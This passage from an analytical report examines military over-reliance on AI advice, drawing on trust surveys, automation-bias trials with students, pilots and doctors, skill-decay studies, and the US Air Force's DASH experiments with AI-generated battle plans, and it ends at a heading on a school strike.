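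As the researchers expected, the relationship between AI background and changing an answer on AI advice was a curve. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least AI background changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with an intermediate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. For familiarity alone, the rates were 19%, 29% and 22%.

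This is probably the best-known argument against very short AI courses, since 45 minutes might move a soldier from ignorance to overconfidence. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because these rates include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who accepts a correction adds to the 25% just as much as someone who abandons a right answer, so the people who follow AI advice most often may not be the ones who rely on it too much.

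The falling side of the curve is also uncertain. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. Based on Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients, the 16% seems to correspond to a score of 1, which no respondent reached. At 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

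Kahn and colleagues use this curve to explain the West Point result, arguing that the cadets had already passed the overconfident stage. The cadets' average score was 0.41. But the published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, which would make the typical cadet as ready to follow AI as anyone. The unadjusted averages fit the explanation better, because they peak at around 0.2 and decline after about 0.3. The scores are also not fully comparable, because the researchers changed the weights in the index for the second study. The curve is too imprecise to show which side of the peak the cadets were on.

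Another result in the study is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly in practice, about half of the relevant switches by those with little AI background were improvements, rising to nearly 70% for those with the most. People with more background seem to have been better at telling which advice to take, and a course ought to teach that skill.

Skill mattered as well. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. This supports the simpler explanation for the cadets' performance.

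Horowitz and Kahn originally justified surveying the public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point result is evidence against that assumption, whatever caused the difference, and makes it harder to apply findings from civilian volunteers to officers.

### What officers and cadets say they trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, has asked military people how far they trust AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that nearly 100 gave usable answers and describes them as a convenience sample. The sample is small, but the services choose their future generals and admirals from officers at these colleges.

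Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected trust.

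Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most, and average trust was 0.47 for technologies that killed the largest number of civilians. Precision came next among the technical features, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least. The officers trusted control shared between people and machine (0.68) more than full autonomy (0.59) or purely manual operation. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had the same technology made no difference.

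These preferences are reasonable, and they suggest that senior officers do not trust AI automatically. But the survey told them how precise the technology was and how many people it had killed before they decided how far to trust it. An officer using a real system would not have that information when deciding. The scenario also described a battlefield technology, and an officer who distrusts an autonomous weapon might trust planning software completely. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one to the other, but invites sceptics to test this.

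In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

This does not necessarily conflict with the West Point result, because the two studies compared cadets with different groups. Lushenko compared cadets with officers who were often twenty years older, and Kahn and colleagues compared them with civilians of their own age. Cadets could trust AI more than colonels do and still accept less bad advice than other people in their twenties. The cadets also came from different institutions, and only those at West Point had to act on the advice.

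*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues treat cadets as "AI natives" who may use the technology well because they grew up with it, but Sparrow is less sure. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he, Lushenko and the philosopher Adam Henschke discussed whether armies should defer to young people on technology. Sparrow argued that growing up with something can make people less critical of it than they should be. Henschke added that whether people trust a machine is a separate matter from whether it deserves their trust.

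Lushenko said in the same discussion that cadets "can be trained to trust and support" teams in which an AI directs human soldiers. That would be a worrying goal for a course unless the AI had been shown to be trustworthy, and a rise in students' average trust would not show that the course had worked.

Trust may not determine what officers do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. On a podcast, Lushenko blamed military culture, in which senior leaders describe AI as a decisive advantage and officers learn to support it. The West Point data are another reason to be careful with surveys of trust. Kahn and colleagues asked participants seven questions about their trust in AI, and the answers did not predict who would follow its wrong advice.

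## Trials of training as a remedy for over-reliance

The West Point researchers could not tell whether training had made the cadets harder to mislead, because the training was not assigned at random. Psychologists have run trials comparing kinds of training, though with students instead of officers, and related experiments have tested pilots and doctors. Warnings and practice each reduced mainly the kind of mistake they addressed, and neither eliminated over-reliance.

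### Orders to verify and warnings about bias

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began by measuring over-reliance. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed in 12 of 100 events. Six times it gave no alert when the gauges or map called for action, and six times it gave an instruction that contradicted them. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

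Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without the aid missed 3%.

Students still did better with the aid than without it, making about 11 errors in 100 events compared with about 16. But following the aid's advice every time would have produced only 12. The students caught between five and six of the aid's mistakes and made about five of their own on events it had handled correctly, so by the earlier formula their oversight removed less than one error in 100 events.

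These students underestimated the aid, guessing afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it too often, so a course that makes officers more sceptical of AI may not change how they use it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Each student or pair received one of three kinds of instruction.

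| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check it | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check it, and these are the two errors people tend to make | 2.59 | 43% |

The briefing on the two errors made a statistically significant difference, but the order to check and the word "Verify", which half the crews saw beside every directive, did not. Errors of omission stayed at about 1.85 out of six whatever the instruction. Having a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

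A likely reason for the difference between the two kinds of error is that a wrong directive gives a trained person something to check. When the aid gives no alert, nothing prompts the person to look at the gauges, and the joystick task still occupies their attention. People warned about omissions therefore need to develop a habit of scanning the gauges, which a few minutes of instruction probably can't create.

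Even the successful briefing may have led people to reject more good advice, because they had just heard about bad advice, and Skitka's comparison does not count those errors. If a machine is right 98% of the time, reducing the share of wrong advice that people follow from 64% to 43% prevents about four errors per 1,000 recommendations. Wrongly rejecting an extra 0.4% of the right advice would add about four errors and cancel the benefit. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the briefing prevents 21 errors per 1,000 recommendations and would still be worthwhile unless wrongful rejections rose by more than 2.3 percentage points. A warning about bias is therefore more useful when the system is less accurate.

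*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated. But a short briefing that reduces the share from 64% to 43% is worth the time if the effect lasts. Skitka tested the students straight after the briefing, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted a month.

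### Pilots who knew the rule

Professional pilots did not do obviously better. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

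These pilots would have passed a written test on automation bias, so a quiz at the end of a short AI course would be a poor measure of what officers do when they use the system.

Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there, a fault also found in the Vincennes crew's testimony.

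*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a better result from a simulated combat identification task, in which 52 students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. The two results may be compatible, because a pilot is already responsible for the aircraft and gains little from a reminder, while a student in a laboratory is normally not responsible for the outcome. Officers are more like the pilots in this respect, so requiring another signature from them would probably not change much.

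### Letting trainees see the machine fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in Berlin, describes an experiment that tested practice instead of warnings. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and the researchers analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first practised finding faults by hand for four hours, then returned on another day to train with the aid.

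The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for one group. For the other, it missed two of ten faults, and the instructor told trainees after each session how many faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

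The practice made trainees monitor the system more closely. Those who had seen the aid miss faults looked up information about 19 times a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with 14 times for those who had only heard the warning. At the first missed fault, 18% of the practice group failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the warning-only group. These percentages are rough because the groups are small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. At the second missed fault the rates were 18% and 22%, apparently because the warning-only group had learned more from experiencing one real failure than from the warning.

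The practice did not affect how people handled the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. On the earlier faults, both groups had checked about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis.

An earlier experiment by the Berlin group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, instead planted false diagnoses in the training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when it showed no alarm. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable without extending the lesson to its other functions. This is sensible, but it makes teaching harder. A course on targeting software would need examples of missed vehicles, wrong labels, old images presented as current and false statements in summaries, because practice with one kind of error may do little to help officers catch the others.

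Trainees can also check the evidence and still miss the error. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. They either did not take in the evidence or decided that the machine was more likely to be right. An instructor who only counts how many readings trainees open would miss this group.

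Ordinary use of a good system tends to teach the opposite lesson. In research on driver assistance that Kahn and colleagues cite, drivers with no training could come to misuse or misunderstand a system after only a few trips, and people who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others. The same could happen when an officer moves from a well-tested application to a new one on the same platform. Planted errors are a way of supplying the failures that normal use hides, and the Berlin results suggest some rules for them:

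- Reveal each planted error soon afterwards, since a trainee who never learns of it has only seen one more apparent success.
- Mix the errors with plenty of good advice and count wrongful rejections too, or trainees can succeed by refusing everything.
- Keep them in exercises, where nobody can act on a false target.
- Repeat them when the software changes.

Medical schools have started to try similar lessons. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a chatbot exercise, and notes that such teaching has rarely been evaluated.

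### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the most relevant recent trial, a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan. All 44 had completed a fairly long AI course of 20 hours, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

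*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

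These averages understate the harm from the errors, because three of the six cases in the faulty set had none. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given the faulty set got only about 62% of the other three right.

Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training failed. Without the course, the score on the faulty cases might have been 40%. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether bad advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. It does show that many doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction, more than three times the length of the Army's operator course for Maven.

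Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A course that taught those doctors only to be suspicious of the model would not have addressed their under-use of it.

Written cases may exaggerate over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a field trial, tested for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is encouraging, but the trial included no planted errors, so it could not measure how many the doctors would have caught. The doctors could also question the patient in front of them. An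 officer who can question a patrol on the ground is in a similar position, but an officer with only the software's summary is closer to the doctors reading written cases.

### Too little weight on AI, and too little effort

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) explains how people can undervalue a machine's advice and still put in less effort when they have it. In the paper's online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, using an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true.

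Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. If *x* is reliable, someone who simply follows it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. An estimate of 95% gives 95% accuracy, and so does an estimate of 5%, because the person answers "false". Agarwal and colleagues compared this accuracy with the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing *x*. When the AI was confident, people were clearly less accurate than they would have been by following it, because they gave their own impressions too much weight.

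The participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but were overconfident in what they already believed. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information. They needed to learn how often their first impressions were wrong, which a lecture on the dangers of AI does not teach.

The best arrangement in the experiment let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing. The researchers estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything.

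That may suit a headquarters sorting supply requests, but several of the policy's assumptions fail in targeting. It depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, but the experimental Air Force system that reported 90% confidence was right about 25% of the time. An enemy can also use decoys to make software report high confidence in wrong answers. And the researchers counted all errors equally, although striking a school is far worse than missing a truck.

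### Changing the screen, the order and the time

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team that tested the doctors in Pakistan kept the AI training but changed what doctors saw. All 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

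The trial gives good reason to try such cues, but it may overstate how well they work. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models are more likely to share mistakes that arise on their own, as happened with the chatbots that were all given the same old version of a regulation. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and doctors who had learned to rely on it could do worse than before.

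Explanations seem less useful than they sound. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they received systematically biased AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to only 63.9%, not a significant improvement. *Black Box Warfare* reports that more detail made Israeli personnel readier to approve a strike, which does not help when the advice is bad.

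Changing the order of work takes few resources by comparison. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu said that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Doctors did this too, and written explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. Software could hide the recommendation until the officer has entered a judgement, but the officer would then have to do the work that the software was supposed to save. At five minutes per independent judgement, 200 recommendations in a shift would take nearly 17 hours. Doing this for a random tenth would take 100 minutes. It would directly protect only those 20 decisions, but it would keep the officer in practice and show how often the officer and the machine disagree.

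More time would probably help, although none of these trials isolates its effect. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could use other references, but many still followed bad advice. Some of the Berlin students had looked at all the evidence they needed. Extra time lets people check the advice, but they still have to look at the right evidence and believe what they find.

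### Skill decay

Training may teach officers to check a machine's work, but they also need to remain able to do that work themselves. Bainbridge pointed out that when a person has to take over from automation, something has usually gone wrong, so the task demands more skill than normal.

The best-known recent evidence comes from 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. AI software can mark possible growths on their screen. After they began using it routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. This drop of about a fifth quickly became a standard warning about AI and skill.

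But the study compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never used AI. The patients, the workload or the reasons for the examinations may have changed between the periods. Sánchez classes such before-and-after comparisons as a signal that needs further testing. Even if using AI did lead the doctors to find fewer growths, they may have been paying less attention without the familiar prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

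*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison, planned in advance, at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

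| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The software had helped them while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing lasting from it. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed.

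This weakens the Polish warning but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in finding them. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), retrospectively compared six doctors and found instead that those who had learned with AI later did better on their own. With six people, though, one talented trainee could produce that result.

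People in aviation have worried about the problem for longer, but their data are not much better. A report from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found good evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, but little research on whether they lost their manual flying skills, and most of the evidence for that loss was anecdotal. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found in the laboratory that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids tested.

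Staff officers could lose more skill than the colonoscopy doctors did, or never acquire it, if software drafts the whole plan and they practise only editing. Doctors using AI still steer the instrument and watch the screen throughout a colonoscopy, so they practise most of the skill daily. No trial has measured whether officers lose planning skill in this way or fail to acquire it.

### Which results apply to officers in a hurry

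Simple orders to verify would probably fail with military officers too. Skitka's students had a second task competing for their attention, as staff officers usually do, and professional pilots also broke a rule they knew. Checking was easier for the students, too, because they only had to glance at gauges that were always right, while an officer may have to find another source that is itself old, incomplete or the product of enemy deception.

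Adding a second reviewer may help little for the same reason, especially if that person is also busy and sees the machine's recommendation first. The pairs of students worked from the same screen and heard about the same alerts. A second officer who judged the evidence before seeing either the recommendation or the first officer's decision would be a more independent check, but no trial here tested this.

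Practice with failures should also carry over, because it helped by directing attention to a part of the system that people had seen go wrong. Patriot crews whose drills had taught them to trust the software lacked this experience. It is less certain whether the effect would last, or whether it would hold without feedback. The Berlin students took the test on the same day as the training, while an officer may not meet a serious error until months after a course. The students also learned how many faults they had detected, which officers in combat often do not. Units would have to repeat the exercises to keep the effect, and nobody has yet worked out how often.

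The exact error rates probably won't carry over to military use. In the experiments with Skitka's aid and the Pakistani doctors, researchers made between 12% and 50% of the advice wrong so that there would be enough errors to count. A good military system may be wrong much less often, which would give people fewer reminders to check it. If doctors with 20 hours of training and twelve minutes per case followed so much bad advice, an officer with a six-hour course and three minutes per case will probably follow more. A commander who wants officers to follow less bad advice has to accept fewer recommendations per shift or decide beforehand which ones will get a full check.

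## The US Air Force experiments with AI-generated battle plans

Limiting how many recommendations an officer reviews per shift is hard when software can produce thousands in an hour. The US Air Force has been testing such software since April 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets, work through simulated problems with and without AI tools. In the third round, the best tool's plans were viable twice as often as the battle managers' plans. An officer reviewing that tool's output would have to find occasional mistakes in plans usually better than his or her own.

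### How the experiments work

The Air Force divides battle management into 13 functions, and each round in 2025 tested tools for one of them. Companies sent small teams of programmers to an unclassified office in Las Vegas for two weeks, where a team of military programmers joined them. The programmers watched a crew work through a simulated battle without AI, wrote software to help, and improved it with the crew's advice. The crew then used the tools on a similar scenario.

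According to the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the organisers planned to score the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. They wanted to know how many decisions the people and machines missed, how fast and accurate they were together, and how confident the operators felt.

| Round | Programming teams and operators | Task | Main published result |
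|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 companies, 1 military team; US and Canadian operators | Decide which actions are possible, allowed and desirable, from strikes to resupply | Decisions seven times faster, with errors "on par" with people's |
| July 2025 | 6 companies, 1 military team; US operators | Rank the available weapons for each target | 30 times as many options, with similar error rates |
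| September 2025 | 6 companies, 1 military team; US, Canadian and British operators | Build complete courses of action | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| May 2026 | 6 companies, 1 military team; US Air Force and Space Force operators | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time one took by hand |
| July 2026 | Company and military teams; US crew led by a Space Force member | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No accuracy figures |

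Many of these results come from press releases by Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs. Henley (2025) also reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the first round's tools needed "minimal training", which seems to mean training to operate them rather than to judge their output. Crews did the run without AI first, so practice may explain some of their improvement, though practice alone probably wouldn't produce a sevenfold one.

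### 6,000 solutions in an hour

In the July 2025 round, an order to deal with a target appeared on the battle manager's screen, and the software ranked suitable weapons, often with reasons. Col. John Ohlund, who leads the series, told DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*) that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. He said the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

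Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which looks normal unless the reader checks the forecast and knows how the weapon finds its target. Claude said two weeks was not enough time for the programmers to build in "checks and balances".

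Both officers could be right, because the same error rate produces more bad plans when there are more plans. If 70% of 6,000 plans are valid, the other 1,800 are not. A crew with the same error rate that writes three plans will typically produce one bad plan, and its members will remember how they wrote it.

Nobody could read all of that output in time. Reading the 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours, and ten seconds is barely enough to see which weapon a plan uses. At three minutes each, it would take 300 hours. An officer who spent an hour reading only the top five for each of the 20 problems would have 36 seconds per plan and would leave 5,900 unread.

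The officer therefore chooses from options the computer has already selected. Ohlund describes this as a move from "human in the loop", where a person helps create the options, to "human on the loop", where the computer prioritizes its recommendations and a person makes the final decisions, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. That person may still decide without anyone having checked the ranking.

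A bad ranking can place the best plan at number 40, where the officer has no reason to look, and move bad plans up the list. Software that ignores cloud will overrate infrared weapons on a cloudy day, so plans that use them will rise towards the top. Even if 90% of all the plans are valid, the share among the top five could then be much lower. A good ranking would raise that share. The Air Force has not published whether its percentages cover every plan or only the highest-ranked ones. Crews could test the ranking in an exercise by reading 20 plans picked at random from further down the list and counting how many they prefer to the top-ranked plan.

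The results for the company whose tool needed one correction are somewhat encouraging. A single fault caused at least 20 of the tool's 30 percentage points of error, so an officer who understood one of those mistakes could have looked for the same fault in every other plan. Instructors can quickly teach officers to recognize a fault like that, and programmers can remove it.

### What "97% viable" means

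The tools had a broader task in the September 2025 round. They started with a target and a weapon and had to plan everything else the attack needed, such as refuelling, jamming, routes and timing. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged. In others, crews had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled Navy ship.

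*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the AI systems could produce a plan in under a minute and that the best achieved "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and valid.

Henley does not define either term or identify the judges. A viable plan is presumably one that a force could carry out with the aircraft, fuel, weapons and time it has, which is a lower standard than being the best plan or a wise one. It is also unclear how the judges treated plans that were nearly right. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the AI's output as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. If the judges passed unfinished plans, 97% means much less than if they required plans that were ready to use. They could also have been more lenient towards one side if they knew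 which plans came from a machine, and the Air Force has not published whether they knew.

The score may also be weak evidence about the weather errors that Claude described, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could have scored 97% without recognizing that cloud would blind a missile.

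The best tool scored 97%, but the Air Force has not published an average. If the other six tools averaged 60%, the average for all seven would be about 65%. Luck may also have raised the best score. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 90% of the time, and judges marked 30 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool would produce 29 or more viable plans, or about 97%. A larger sample would reduce the role of luck, but the number of plans the judges marked is not public either.

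Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked, and people forgot or misremembered some of the information. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

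Luck and careful preparation are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, so the best tool probably planned better than these people on these problems. But the round does not show that a typical tool would beat an experienced staff doing its usual work.

### Reviewing a tool that plans better than you do

If a tool really is that good, what an officer does after rejecting a plan matters. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 plans, of which 970 are viable, and the officer rejects 15 of the 30 bad ones and 20 of the good ones. If the officer writes 35 replacements and 48% of them are viable, that gives about 17 good plans, compared with 20 among those rejected. The review lowers the total from 970 viable plans to about 967, even though the officer caught half of the bad ones.

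The officer could instead ask the machine for another plan in each of the 35 cases. If 97% of the replacements are viable, about 34 of the 35 will work. A wrong rejection then does very little harm, so officers with a fast and accurate tool can reject any plan that looks doubtful. In the earlier error formula, by contrast, wrongly rejecting correct advice was the main danger of reviewing an accurate machine.

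Replacing a faulty plan only works if the new plan does not repeat the fault. A tool that ignores cloud cover may replace one infrared missile with another. The officer therefore has to identify the fault and ask for a plan without it, which takes more knowledge than sensing that something is wrong. Lower-ranked plans may also be viable but riskier or more expensive.

Training officers to review AI-generated plans overlaps with training them to plan, but is not the same. A planner has to make every part of an operation fit together, whereas a reviewer can reject a plan after finding one serious fault. People who produce a viable plan only half the time may still be good at spotting bad ones, especially if they can look up a fuel figure or a missile's range rather than rely on memory. Reviewers could practise finding planted errors, such as a tanker that arrives too late, among many sound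 plans.

Officers also need to know the equipment in the plan. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, an operator in the July 2025 round, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software's suggestions made him consider satellites and ships he would not have thought of. Such suggestions are one of the tools' main benefits, but they are also where an Air Force reviewer is least able to spot a mistake. Headquarters could send the naval part of a plan to a naval officer, but that would use up some of the time the software saves. Teaching every battle manager the limits of other services' weapons would take much longer than teaching them to use the software.

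Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that each tool should have a narrow job, at least at first, so that operators can still judge roughly what its results should look like. A simple program could do some checks without a human, such as rejecting any plan that uses an infrared weapon in heavy cloud. Officers would then have more time to look for faults that nobody has yet written a rule for.

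### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force moved towards broader tools by connecting three from different companies, so that one recommended actions, the next chose weapons and the last built full plans. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that one task had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour by hand, and that they completed five or six in that time with the tool. That is about ten minutes per task, which is enough for crews to check the results properly if they use the time to do so.

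Mistakes can build up along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, about 91% of the finished plans will contain no error. If each tool is right 90% of the time, the share falls to 73%. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may find nothing wrong with the routes and fuel but miss that the first tool recommended an action the rules of engagement forbid.

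Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that all the tools used the same screen layout, whichever company's software was running. This makes them easier to learn, but operators may not notice when the Air Force replaces a reliable tool with a worse one. Showing the tool's name and version beside each plan would help them notice.

In the July 2026 round, apparently the latest the Air Force has described, the rules of engagement changed during the simulation, so a plan that was lawful when the software wrote it could have become unlawful before anyone approved it. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the scenarios included ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder for judges to agree on which plans are bad.

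### How often operators caught bad plans

There is no published figure for how often operators caught bad plans in any round. Researchers studied the operators' workload. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the September round, lists the same questions as the first round's notice, covering missed decisions, speed, accuracy and confidence. The accuracy question covers people and machines together, so a team could have high accuracy and confident operators whether those operators caught the machine's errors or approved everything from a machine that made few errors.

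The Air Force may be able to answer the question from data it already has, by having judges score both the plans the software offered and the ones operators approved. It restricts access to at least one report on an earlier experiment, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), so it may already have made this comparison privately.

With a very good tool, however, ordinary use would produce too few errors to measure how often operators catch them. An operator who approves five or six plans an hour from a tool that is 97% accurate will see a bad one about every six hours. Measuring the catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 bad plans, or around 600 hours of work. If the organisers planted faults so that one plan in five was bad, the measurement would take about 90 hours. Ten operators could finish in nine hours each, which would easily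 fit into a two-week sprint. But with errors this frequent, the result would probably be closer to the operators' best performance than to their performance on an ordinary night.

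## The strike on the school in Minab

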